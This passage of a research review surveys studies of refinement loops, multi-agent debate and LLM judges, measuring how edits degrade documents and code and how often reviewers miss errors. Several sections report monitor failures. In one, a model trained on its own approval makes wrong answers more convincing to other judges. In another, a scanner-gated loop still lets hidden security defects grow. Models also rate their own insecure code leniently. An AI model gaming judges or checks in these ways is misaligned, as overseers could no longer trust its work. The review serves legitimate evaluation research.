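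Giving models tools to read and write files and run code didn't help. The four GPT models tested this way lost about 6 points more on average than they did without tools, though the gap for GPT 5.4 was only 3 points. The tool system was basic, and the models often used it to rewrite whole files instead of making small changes.

### Steady loss and sudden failure

An editor that preserves 98.6% of a document at each step will leave about 75% after 20 steps (0.986²⁰), which matches the average for the three best models. A loss that would be easy to overlook in one edit can therefore become serious over many.

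But the damage in DELEGATE-52 didn't build up so evenly. The best three models lost an average of 4.9% in the first round trip. At that rate, only about 60% would have remained after ten. Most of the loss came from rare severe failures, and many documents had none. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62% of runs had no severe failure, while the others lost an average of about 50 points to such failures. Few documents therefore ended up near the average score.

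A sudden failure should be easier for a judge to catch than a slow decline, because most of the damage appears in one comparison. However, the best models mostly corrupted content instead of deleting it, and a document with the right length and layout can look intact even when its figures are wrong. Missing content accounted for only 22% to 27% of the loss with the two Claude models, compared with at least 70% with the weakest models.

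In their main experiment, Laban and colleagues had no judge review the edits, so it shows decline without monitoring. Afterwards, they had GPT 5.4 compare thousands of edited documents with the originals. Its scores correlated at 0.63 with the programs' scores, and at only 0.47 when the two documents were similar in length. It also tended to overrate damaged documents. A judge that compares only neighbouring versions lacks the advantage of seeing the original.

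In a later Microsoft post, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the researchers describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of whether content survives repeated editing with little supervision. They say it doesn't measure a model's overall ability, task completion or user satisfaction. They also say that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised tools, but give no figures for how much.

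The method has other limits. A model can score highly with a poor edit that happens to be easy to reverse. The edits also follow specific instructions, whereas a model in a refinement loop looks for things to improve. Newer models may well do better, since GPT 5.4 preserved far more than GPT-4o, which is only 16 months older. No one seems to have published a rerun with models released after the original test.

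### Code that agents keep extending

Every new feature has to fit the existing code, so a poor early decision can make later work harder. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 coding agents on 36 programs built in stages, with each agent extending its own code as the requirements grew. One program, a tool for searching source code, starts with Python files, then has to support JavaScript and C++, and later Go, Rust and Java. An agent that designs the first version around Python alone will have to rewrite much of it.

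The researchers measured structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in overcomplicated functions. They gave each function a mass:

mass = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that is in functions with more than 10 paths. For example, a program might have one function with 12 paths and 100 lines, and four functions with 5 paths and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 120 and the small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 120 / 200, or 0.6.

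Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs. In one run, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's code grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, partly because the model repeated almost the same code for each of seven options. In the histories of 473 open-source Python projects, erosion rose in 53% of cases, and about a fifth as fast per step as in the agents' runs. The speeds aren't directly comparable, because every stage of the benchmark adds requirements, while the researchers sampled ordinary code changes from the human projects.

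Instructions to avoid bloated code lowered GPT 5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21. But the share of stages at which its program passed every test fell from 14.8%, the best result in the study, to 9.2%. Across the models, such instructions mostly improved the initial code without slowing its decline.

The agents never saw their quality scores, and no judge reviewed the code between stages. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, October 2026) reported SlopCodeBench results for newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. Models that scored higher on a separate programming benchmark had much less erosion. This finding is about the amount of erosion, so it doesn't show whether the newer models' code still gets worse from stage to stage.

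### Security flaws that accumulate

Code can work correctly and still be insecure. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten C and Java programs in which experts and analysis tools had found no security flaws. GPT-4o revised each program ten times under each of four kinds of instruction: make it faster, add features, make it more secure, or simply improve it. The researchers checked every version with analysis tools and by hand.

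The average program had 2.1 flaws in the first rounds, 4.7 in the middle rounds and 6.2 in the last three. Requests for better security led to the fewest flaws, 38 of the 387, but still left the programs less secure than they were at the start. When asked to make one program faster, GPT-4o removed a check that kept the program from accessing memory outside its limits. By round 7, GPT-4o had added several ways for the program to use memory it had already released.

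The number of flaws differed significantly between the first three rounds and the last three, but not between neighbouring rounds. Anyone comparing each version only with the previous one would have had little evidence of decline. The study used only ten starting programs and one model from 2024. Its abstract reports a 37.6% increase in critical flaws after five rounds, but the results section doesn't explain where this figure comes from.

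In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with GPT-5-Nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. According to an automatic scanner, 4.2% to 10.5% of runs, depending on the model, had more serious flaws after ten rounds than at the start, so most runs showed no decline on this measure.

The researchers then tested a gate with GPT-5-Nano. The scanner checked every revision, and the loop rejected any that added a flaw. As expected from checking every step, the number of serious flaws the scanner could detect did not rise from start to end in any run. But Claude Opus 4.5, which reviewed the code outside the loop, found more hidden security defects at the end than at the start in 20.8% of runs, compared with 12.5% without the gate.

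These hidden defects resemble the missing details in the returns policy. When asked to simplify one program, the model deleted the function that checked users' input. The scanner did not flag this because the database commands still followed a safe pattern.

Chen and colleagues suggest that passing the scan encouraged the model to make riskier changes. The evidence is weak, because the percentages amount to about 20 and 12 of 96 runs, a difference that could be due to chance. Still, if the reviewing model's counts are right, the gate didn't prevent the hidden decline. A fuller system, which also rejected revisions that removed protective code, reduced the share of runs with more hidden defects to 2.1%.

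This is the only one of these long-run experiments in which an automatic check passed or failed every step, and that check was a scanner, not a language model. DELEGATE-52, SlopCodeBench and the study by Shukla and colleagues had no judge checking the work during the run, so they show only that quality declined without monitoring. Chen and colleagues also tested a version of Self-Refine, in which a model criticised the code, and 10.4% of those runs ended with more hidden defects. They didn't report whether the critic judged the code to have improved, so this result doesn't show that the decline went undetected.

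### Where extra turns help and where they hurt

In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1 8B, on scientific ideas, code and difficult maths problems. Each area had 50 tasks, and the models worked on each task for 12 turns. After the first turn, a model saw only its latest answer and an instruction, which was either a vague request to improve the answer or something more specific. The researchers scored every turn afterwards, so no judge was involved while the models revised their answers.

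Code got much worse with extra turns. When told to make the code faster, Claude wrote programs that passed their tests 90% of the time on the first turn and almost never by the fourth. Vague instructions made its code more than 40 times as long. The model was no longer shown the task, so it could easily break a requirement it no longer knew about. An ordinary loop would keep showing it the task and would probably do less damage.

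In maths, by contrast, Claude's average accuracy rose from 32.4% to 45.2% over the 12 turns, and most of the new correct answers came in the last five. The results depended heavily on the instruction. Claude ended at 76% when the researchers asked for more detail on each step, but accuracy often stayed below 20% when they asked for a different method. Writing out the steps may force a model to deal with a gap in its reasoning, while a vague request to improve a solution mostly led models to repeat it.

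The maths gains may be smaller than reported. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, averaged 6.9% on the first turn but reached 82% with requests for more detail, which was higher than the much stronger Claude. Gemini had the correct solution when it graded the answers, but it received all 12 turns together, so it might have scored later answers higher because of their position or length.

For ideas, the effect depended on what the researchers asked for. Requests for novelty made ideas more original in the early turns but less feasible later, while requests for practicality brought Claude's ideas close to full marks for clarity and feasibility by turn 8. These scores came from Gemini, not from scientists. A count of new phrases gives firmer evidence that some models ran out of new material. When the researchers asked Llama for novelty, its last answer was 16 times as long as its first, but less than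 a tenth of the phrases in it were new.

### More rounds or more attempts

Even when a refinement loop improves the output, the same computing might improve it more if used another way. A loop that calls a model four times has an advantage over a single attempt, so a fair test would also give the alternative four calls. Kadam reviewed 628 studies of methods for improving AI-written code and found that few made such a comparison.

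Kadam then ran one with best-of-N selection as the alternative, keeping the program ranked highest by an automatic system based largely on code-analysis tools. With four calls per method, best-of-N matched or beat each of five other methods, including self-refinement and a separate reviewer, in at least 13 of 16 comparisons. The comparisons used measures not used in the ranking, such as security tests.

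In a wider test of 66 published techniques on Gemma 4 31B, 51 achieved their intended goal better than a single attempt did. Only one clearly beat best-of-N, which is no more than chance would produce, and 22 were clearly worse. One possible reason is that best-of-N starts every attempt from the original task, so a mistake in one can't carry over into the next. But in the main experiment, the programs that best-of-N chose with both Gemma models did worse on the hidden tests of HumanEval+, an older coding benchmark, as the number of attempts grew.

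Kadam also tested a loop that revised code to remove warnings from analysis tools. It removed more than 60% of the maintainability warnings on all four models, including Claude Opus 5.5, and removed more than best-of-N did. But a language model outside the loop rated the resulting code below best-of-N's on every model. This outside judge's ratings correlated at 0.67 with those of three software engineers at Kadam's company who weren't authors of the paper.

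The loop kept a revision only if it passed the public tests, but three of the four models still scored 5 to 10 points lower on HumanEval+'s hidden tests than with a single attempt. Kadam found no such loss on contest problems published after the models' training cutoff, so the drop may be due more to the old benchmark than to the revisions.

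## How errors spread between agents

In a team of agents, an error can pass between agents as well as between drafts. A later agent may catch it. But if that agent assumes the earlier work is correct, its approval makes the error look more reliable.

### One wrong answer in a pipeline

*Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026) describes a case in which a reviewer repeated a writer's error. The models had to find how many whole numbers below 1,000 have exactly three divisors. These numbers are the squares of the primes up to 31, so the answer is 11. Llama 3.1 8B, the writer, stopped its list of primes at 29 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B answered 11 when it worked alone. As the reviewer, it correctly worked out that the list should run to 31, but then copied Llama's list and answered 10.

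Suppose the solution now goes to an editor agent, which turns it into a worked example for a textbook. One model wrote the solution and another checked it, so the editor has little reason to count the primes again. The tidier layout will also make the missing 31 harder for a reader to notice.

Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, describe four things that can happen at each such step. Applied to the reviewer in this example, they are:

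| Outcome | Writer's answer | Reviewer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct work kept | 11 | 11 |
| Error inherited | 10 | 10 |
| Error found and fixed | 10 | 11 |
| Error found and replaced by another | 10 | 12 |

A reviewer can also change a right answer to a wrong one. The researchers considered this rare and counted it with the last outcome.

### How often a changed answer is right

Nilayam and colleagues tested debate and self-correction on maths and science questions with known answers, and measured accuracy rather than a judge's scores. They counted an error as found whenever an agent changed its answer, so some of these detections may have happened by chance. The agents were also revising their own earlier answers, whereas a reviewer in a pipeline receives another agent's.

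Across 14 combinations of model, task and method, between 53% and 94% of the changed answers were wrong. The rate at which agents changed their answers varied far more. The table shows some of the results from debates with three agents and five rounds.

| Model and task | Answers changed | Changed answers that were wrong | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, school maths | 11.9% | 93.7% | 42.0% | 33.0% |
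| GPT-4.1, competition maths | 21.0% | 84.2% | 36.7% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1, hard maths | 9.2% | 78.7% | 75.9% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4.1, expert science | 8.4% | 66.9% | 66.4% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, expert science | 1.7% | 53.5% | 68.6% | 74.1% |

Accuracy can rise even when most changes end in a wrong answer. In Nilayam and colleagues' results on competition maths, 84% of GPT-4.1's changed answers were wrong, yet accuracy rose by 8.5 points. This contradicts their conclusion that adding agents or rounds can't improve accuracy in such cases. Replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't change accuracy, so by the break-even rule the result depends on how many wrong answers the agents fix and how many right ones they spoil. They also report that less than 2% of changes started from a right answer. That is hard to reconcile with Llama's nine-point fall, because accuracy can only fall if right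 answers are lost.

Replacing one error with another still matters to anyone supervising the agents. They can see in the log that a reviewer found a problem and the writer responded, which looks like a working check even though the new answer is also wrong.

The same paper tried to reproduce the gains on school maths that Du and colleagues reported in 2023 for debate with GPT-3.5. With GPT-4.1, average accuracy went from 91.3% to 90.7% over the debate, and with GPT-4.1 mini it started and ended at 93.3%. This was a single run on 100 questions, so it can't rule out a small effect. Accuracy probably didn't rise because these models had few mistakes left to fix, which fits with GPT-4.1's gain on competition maths. Most of that gain came in the first round of discussion, which the researchers compare to a majority vote.

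### Why agents can agree on a wrong answer

Agreement is good evidence when people reach the same answer separately. If five agents each get a question wrong 30% of the time and their errors are independent, all five will be wrong on only 0.24% of questions (0.3⁵), compared with 30% if they always make the same errors. Copies of one model share all their training, so their errors are far from independent even before they exchange any messages.

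Discussion then removes much of the remaining independence between agents. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debate 250 exam questions for three rounds. They were unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five answers written separately. The debate got 56.7% of the questions right. A vote among 16 separate answers used fewer tokens and got 58.1% right, but the difference in accuracy was well within the noise. So the debate produced much more agreement with no sign of greater accuracy. A loop that accepted any unanimous answer would have approved about seven times as many wrong answers with debate as without it.

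*One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, July 2026) examines how much a group's initial answers affect its final one. Groups of small open models answered multiple-choice questions, saw one another's choices and answered again. On questions about common misconceptions, when most of a group started with the right answer, the final consensus was right in 71% to 100% of cases, depending on the run. When most started with a wrong answer, it was right in 0% to 32%. Results were similar on school science questions.

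Most of the groups that began mostly wrong would also have got the wrong answer from a simple vote at the start, so discussion didn't cause all these errors. But it didn't correct them, and it removed the disagreement from which someone might have noticed them. Increasing the group from 6 agents to 24 made no difference. Groups of different models scored 60% to 66%, while their best member scored 71% to 77%. When a minority had the right answer, the majority usually outvoted it.

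Hu also explains why it is hard to let agents accept good corrections while resisting bad ones. Changing an answer does harm exactly when the original answer was right. To block harmful changes reliably, an agent would need a way to identify when its original answer was right, and then it would hardly need the discussion. The best signals, such as the model's stated confidence or its internal activity, scored between 0.64 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model's written reasons for changing its answer scored 0.46, no better than guessing.

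In one of Hu's tests, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice. It switched to the opposite answer after being told, without any supporting argument, that three peers had chosen it. Panels that all gave the same wrong answer caused about 2.2 times as many of these harmful changes as panels whose members disagreed with one another.

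All of Hu's group experiments used small models and multiple-choice questions with known answers. They show how a false consensus can form, but the rates may be quite different for frontier models or for written work.

### Hiding who wrote what

In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested whether agents respond to an argument or to its source. Five copies of a model answered each question, and each copy then saw one other copy's answer. In the normal version, the prompt labelled one answer as the agent's own and the other as a peer's. Both came from the same model, so on average neither deserved more trust.

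When its answer to a medical question differed from its peer's and labels showed whose was whose, Qwen2.5-32B switched to the peer's answer 80% of the time and kept its own 19% of the time. Without the labels, it chose the peer's answer 51% of the time and its own 49%. Across five models and four sets of questions, the labels made agents more likely to choose the peer's answer in 18 of 20 cases. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, labelling work as the judge's own usually raised its score, so a label can bias a model for or against its own work depending on the task.

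Removing the labels reduced harmful switches more than useful ones. With Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, agents gave up a right answer for a peer's wrong one 64% less often, and switched from a wrong answer to a right one 15% less often. Choi and colleagues present this as an improvement in trustworthiness, but their main results don't show that the debates reached more accurate final answers.

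### Five roles compared with two calls

Long pipelines can also lose information in the messages between agents. Prajapati and Mohite (2026), in *Two Calls Beat Five Agents*, ran the small model Qwen2.5-7B as a pipeline of five roles that restate the task, plan, solve, check and give a final answer. They compared this with a two-call loop in which the model answers and then reviews its answer. They measured accuracy using known answers and unit tests, and didn't record a judge's scores.

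| Method | School maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | 75.0% | 96.3% |
| Five roles, JSON messages | 45.0% | 56.0% |
| Five roles, plain-text messages | 82.0% | 81.7% |
| Two-call loop, first answer | 85.4% | 95.1% |
| Two-call loop, final answer | 86.2% | 66.5% |

JSON is a strict data format in which a single missing bracket can make a message unreadable. The model produced broken JSON 30% to 40% of the time. The software passed the fragments to the next role, which had to work from them, and the errors grew with each role.

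The JSON format accounts for the whole loss on maths, because the pipeline beat the single call by 7 points when its roles wrote in plain text instead. On coding, the format accounts for about 26 of the 40 points lost. These figures are rough because the JSON runs covered only 200 of the 500 maths questions and 50 of the 164 coding problems.

The two-call loop scored 4.2 points more than the plain-text pipeline on maths and used about a seventh as many tokens. But its first answer was already right 85.4% of the time, so the review added only 0.8 points. On coding, the review fixed 4 programs and broke 51 because its prompt required a complete function every time. With a prompt that didn't force a rewrite, the loop scored 96.3%. The paper's title is a little misleading, because one well-prompted call accounted for nearly all of the loop's maths score, and the five-role pipeline beat the original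 two-call loop on coding.

These results all come from one 7-billion-parameter model, compressed to run on a home computer. Prajapati and Mohite didn't test larger models, which are generally better at producing valid JSON, so the 37-point gap between the two formats on maths is weak evidence for a similar gap in those models.

### What a stronger reviewer improves

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) compared three reviewers paired with the same writer. The writer, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, answered 100 olympiad maths problems and got 52 right. Each reviewer accepted or rejected those same answers without seeing the correct ones, and the writer revised each rejected answer once.

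| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 48) | Right answers rejected (of 52) | Answers fixed | Answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as writer | 41 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52% |

When the writer's own model reviewed the answers, it found the most errors but also rejected over a third of the correct answers. The writer kept its answer after 15 of these 18 mistaken rejections, which limited the damage, but changed a correct answer to a wrong one after the other three. gpt-oss-20b rejected far fewer answers, and nearly all its rejections were correct. Llama, which could solve almost none of the problems, accepted nearly every answer and doubled the cost with no benefit.

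The stronger reviewer, gpt-oss-20b, was clearly better at deciding which answers to reject, but it is less certain that its criticism led to better repairs. When the writer changed an answer, the new one was right in 12 of 24 cases after gpt-oss-20b's criticism and in 9 of 35 after criticism from the writer's own model. That difference could be due to chance, as could the gap between 64% and 58% in final accuracy.

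Two studies of code review found large differences between reviewer models. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), Claude Opus wrongly rejected 3.8% of correct programs, compared with 18.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku from the same release. In *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026), six AI verifiers searched for faults in code that other agents had moved to new software. The two running Claude Opus 5 produced a failing test in more than half of their rounds, and the other four did so in 22% to 26%. Adding more reviewers may matter less than having a good one. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), programs passed 77% of the time with one reviewer and 75% with two, and neither rate was distinguishable from the rate with no reviewer.

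A strong model can do worse when it reviews a weaker model's answer than when it answers alone. Zhang and Shrestha tested 48 pairs of open models on maths, general knowledge, code and reasoning, with each model reviewing the other, and used programs to grade all the answers. When Qwen3-8B reviewed Llama 3.1 8B's maths answers, accuracy was 33.2 points higher than Llama's alone, but 6.4 points lower than Qwen3-8B's when it answered without seeing Llama's work.

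Across 96 tests, review beat the stronger of the two models working alone only 9 times. As in the prime numbers example, reviewers followed the writer's answer. On questions where the writer was wrong and the reviewer would have been right alone, the final answer was right only 40% of the time when the reviewer was the stronger model and 17% when it was the weaker one. The largest models tested had 72 billion parameters, and Qwen3 ran without its reasoning mode, so current frontier models may copy less. Tanveer doesn't report how many problems gpt-oss-20b could solve alone, so it's unclear whether the model would also have beaten its own review.

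Accurate criticism also has to change the answer to be of use. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 4,181 competition maths problems to two kinds of teams of gpt-oss-120b agents. One was a pipeline in which a planner, a solver and a reviewer worked in sequence, and the other was a group of three peers who discussed a shared answer and had to approve it unanimously. The pipeline reviewer's warnings were right 86% of the time, compared with 64% for the peers'. Yet useful criticism changed the next answer only 34% of the time in the pipeline, compared with 94% in the group, and the group solved more problems.

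Making the solver acknowledge each criticism lowered accuracy. Putting the criticism directly into the solver's working context helped somewhat, but didn't eliminate the accuracy gap between the two designs. The designs differed in many other ways, so ignored criticism may not explain the whole gap. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can't judge a pipeline by its reviewer's accuracy alone.

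### Choosing between answers instead of merging them

When agents disagree, a system can pick one answer, take a vote or blend the answers together. *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) compared these methods on 42 tasks, including coding, ethics and creative writing. The main team was Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Three other models judged whether the result was better than a single answer from Claude Opus, with a score of 0.5 meaning no difference.

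| Method | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed team, judges pick one answer | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Mixed team, agents vote | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Mixed team, a model blends the answers | 0.179 | 0.312 |
| Three copies of Claude Opus, judges pick one | 0.512 | 0.500 |

In the first column, the judges who picked the winning answers also scored them, so their preferences counted twice. With new judges, the mixed team's lead over a single answer fell by nearly two thirds. The 0.611 win rate excludes a third new judge, which called almost every comparison a tie. With that judge included, the win rate was 0.500. No people rated the answers, so the study can't show whether the chosen ones were better.

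Blending still scored low after the judges were changed. Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that blending dilutes the best answer with weaker ones, while picking keeps it intact. This may be why mixed teams did well here and badly in Hu's experiments, where the agents had to reach a consensus and a good answer could be outvoted.

Zhang and Shrestha provide firmer evidence for choosing between answers instead of reviewing them, because their tasks had checkable answers. A simple selector that picked between two models' independent answers was 2.7 to 4.2 points more accurate than having one model review the other, and it cost less. It beat the stronger model alone by about one point, whereas a perfect selector would have gained 7.5 points, so most of the benefit of having two different answers was still lost.

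### Where several agents help

Multi-agent systems show their strongest results on hard problems. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a single agent with several attempts solved 78.8% of the problems, the pipeline solved 85.2%, and the discussion group solved 89.2%. The teams led by 10 to 20 points on most of the harder levels and by at most about 2 points on the easiest. But the pipeline used 8 times as many tokens as the single agent, and the group used 13 times as many. All three could also retry after an evaluator with access to the correct answers rejected their work, and few real loops have such an evaluator.

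Multi-agent systems compare less favourably with alternatives that use a similar amount of computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies and found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer. In 53 of them, the win disappeared when the system was compared with a vote among several separate answers. In one study, accuracy averaged 67.0% for a single answer, 71.5% for a debate among five agents and 74.7% for a vote among the same five agents before they debated. Six of the nine studies were designed to test multi-agent claims sceptically, so the overall count may be too pessimistic.

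Individual studies also disagree. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents matched or beat teams on questions that require combining several facts, when both used the same number of reasoning tokens. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that, with comparable compute, debate beat a vote by 1.3 points on broad exam questions, and a system in which models build on one another's answers beat it by 2.7 points. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested a similar system with Llama 3.1 8B on the same benchmark, it scored 7.2 points below a vote that used equal compute. All of these studies measured accuracy against known answers.

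Mixing model families can help if the models make different mistakes. In *Strategic Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Architecture for Cost-Effective Code Vulnerability Detection* (2026), DeepSeek agents looked for security flaws and a Qwen3 model checked their findings. The checker corrected 41 verdicts and didn't make any correct ones wrong. But the DeepSeek agents had wrongly flagged 119 of 130 harmless programs, which left a lot to correct, and 78 false alarms remained. Different mistakes also don't guarantee a gain. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi mixed Llama and Qwen models, their errors overlapped less, but their votes were hardly more accurate.

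In theory, a team is most clearly justified when each agent has information the others lack. For example, if five agents each search a different set of contracts for expiry dates, they can cover more material, and an error in one set needn't affect the others. If all the agents read the same documents, their discussion can't add information, although it may help them use what they have.

Agents can fail to combine evidence that is split between them. In another of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's tests, five Llama agents each received part of the evidence for a multiple-choice question, and the evidence they had in common pointed to the wrong answer. They chose correctly 18% of the time after debating and 8% of the time when they voted without discussion. Random guessing would have scored 25%. Each of the five agents mentioned all the evidence that it alone held in only 6% of cases. One agent with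 the full evidence got 92.5% right and used about a thirtieth of the tokens. Splitting a task that fits in one agent's context may therefore be a bad choice, at least with a small model like this one.

There is much less evidence about writing, where no program can check the answer. In *LLM Review* (2026), teams of small Llama models wrote stories that scored higher than a single model's, both from a language model judge and on automatic measures of novelty. In the best team, the models criticized one another's drafts but didn't see the revisions, which may have kept their stories from becoming alike. Neither kind of score shows that readers would prefer the stories, and studies where people compare multi-agent writing with a single agent's are hard to find.

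## What fresh and independent judges can detect

A developer who doesn't trust a loop's own judge can add another. Suppose a model drafts a report on a company whose sales rose 20%, from £50 million to £60 million, but the draft gives the growth as 17% because the model divided the increase by the new total. A judge in a new session won't see the earlier messages in which the model explained its figure. A judge from another family of models may be less likely to make the same mistake. A judge that calculates the growth rate before using the draft's figure will have 20% to compare with 17%.

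A judge can be independent in one of these ways but not the others. The same model in a new session may repeat the wrong division, and a different model may accept the 17% figure because the paragraph around it reads well. Researchers have tested all three kinds of independence and found large differences in how much the judges catch.

### Judging in a new session

A fresh judge starts in a new session and sees the work but not the conversation that produced it. In Pan and colleagues' essay experiment, a fresh judge's scores stayed close to the human raters' scores while the in-loop judge's scores rose. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in code, based on tests of ten models that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

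In one test, a model wrote a patch (a set of changes to fix a software bug) and rated its correctness in the same reply, in its next reply, or in a new session where a user's message contained the patch. The researchers also ran the software's own tests on each patch to check independently whether it worked. When a working patch and a broken one were picked at random, the working patch had the higher rating 99% of the time in a new session, 92% in the next reply and 89% in the same reply. Ratings were higher in the original session than in a new one, and the increase was larger for broken patches, so the ratings were less able to distinguish working patches from broken ones.

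The difference can matter a great deal when the stakes are high. In one setting, instructions hidden in the code led the model to write insecure code, and it was five times as likely to approve that code within the conversation where it wrote it as outside it. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more did not consistently help.

Telling a fresh judge who had written the patch typically moved its ratings by less than half a point out of ten. Where the patch appeared in the conversation mattered much more. The bias was strongest when the model had written the patch itself, and it often shrank or disappeared when Khullar and colleagues put another model's patch in the same place. A developer who tests a judge on stored examples may therefore find no problem, then get lenient reviews once the judge is rating its own work in a live loop. The researchers used short exchanges, so their results don't show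 how the bias develops over dozens of rounds.

### How many errors a fresh review finds

A less lenient judge doesn't necessarily find more errors. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song Tae-Eun had Claude Opus 4.6 produce ten Python functions, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts, all for Korean readers. Each piece then got five planted errors, 150 in total, such as a calendar function counting Saturdays as working days. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed each piece under four conditions, and a program matched the problems it reported with the planted errors.

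The table gives three measures. Precision is the share of reported problems that were planted errors, and recall is the share of planted errors that the review found. F1 combines them, and is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session | The work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
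| Same session, one review | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session with the request | The original request and the work | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The paper's first version reported that fresh review beat all three alternatives. The revised version supports only the claim that fresh review beat a second review in the same session. Song originally tested for significance on the first of three runs, in which fresh review scored 37.2%. In the other two runs, it scored 25.0% and 23.7% and did not come first in either.

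Song also excluded one run of the single self-review because 92% of its descriptions of problems appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files, so Song couldn't confirm that they were the model's own output. The run had scored only 19.4%, and excluding it raised the self-review's average from 24.5% to 27.1%. The remaining 1.5-point difference from fresh review could easily be due to chance.

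A difference in language complicates even the result that held up. The fresh reviewers wrote in English and the same-session reviewers in Korean, while the matching program compared both groups' findings with Korean descriptions of the errors. This could have favoured either group.

Planted errors may also be a poor test of how much a new session helps. Khullar and colleagues found that models were most lenient when judging output they had actually produced, and Claude hadn't made the planted errors itself. In a self-review, Claude might miss more of the errors it made naturally. That would reconcile the two studies, but nobody seems to have tested natural errors on a comparable scale.

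On average, fresh review found only 1.4 of the five errors in each piece and reported 3.1 problems that matched none of them. It did better on the errors Song had classed as critical, but still found only 40% of them. A clean report from a fresh session is therefore weak evidence that the work is sound.

### A second round of review

Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, tested whether asking again would find the rest. The study reused the 30 pieces and tried several kinds of second round. In the fullest version, a fresh reviewer asked questions about the work, a separate session answered them, and another fresh reviewer read the work with the questions and answers.

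A second round of review raised recall from 0.53 to 0.61, but false alarms rose from 5.2 to 8.5 per piece, and F1 fell from 0.376 to 0.303. In that round, reviewers found about one new planted error for every nine new false alarms, and they found no new errors in half the pieces. Song's explanation is that reviewers who have to report something new will invent faults once the easy ones are gone, much as critics do in refinement loops. Some reviewers also reported mistakes in the answers to their questions rather than in the work itself.

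These recall figures are about twice those in the first study, even though the model and the planted errors were the same. Song attributes the higher scores to a better matching program. But a single fresh review also reported 9.3 problems per piece, up from 4.5, which better matching can't explain. Neither 27% nor 53% is a reliable estimate of the share of errors a fresh Claude session will find in other work.

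Running the reviews side by side worked better when Song counted only problems that at least two of three separate reviews reported. F1 was then 0.393, slightly above the 0.376 for a single review. Pooling all the findings from two separate reviews lowered F1 to 0.263, the worst result in the study, because pooling keeps every false alarm from either review and the scoring also penalised repeated findings. So the study's conclusion that one round is best applies to accumulating findings, not to using extra reviews to check one another.

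### Judges from other model families

A judge from another company should at least not share the writing model's habits. Zhou tested this with the wrong answers from the self-play experiment on school maths, in which a small Qwen model had trained on its own approval of its answers. Judges that had played no part in the training assessed these wrong answers without seeing the correct ones.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
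|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the writer's own model | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B, a larger relative | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 44% | 55% |

The Qwen model was trained only against its own judgments, but its wrong answers also became more convincing to every other judge. A panel that required all three model families to agree still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one training run, and an average of 65% over three runs.

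The panel of three judges was barely stricter than Llama alone. If the judges had erred independently, all three would have accepted a wrong answer about 47% of the time (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918). Their shared mistakes raised the actual rate by 8 points, but most of the failure came from each judge accepting more than half of the wrong answers on its own.

When Zhou rewarded the model for satisfying all three judges on the panel, the model got no better at maths, but the share of its wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

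Larger judges would catch more of these errors, but they can share mistakes too, and two other studies measured how often that happens.

### Why nine judges can be worth two

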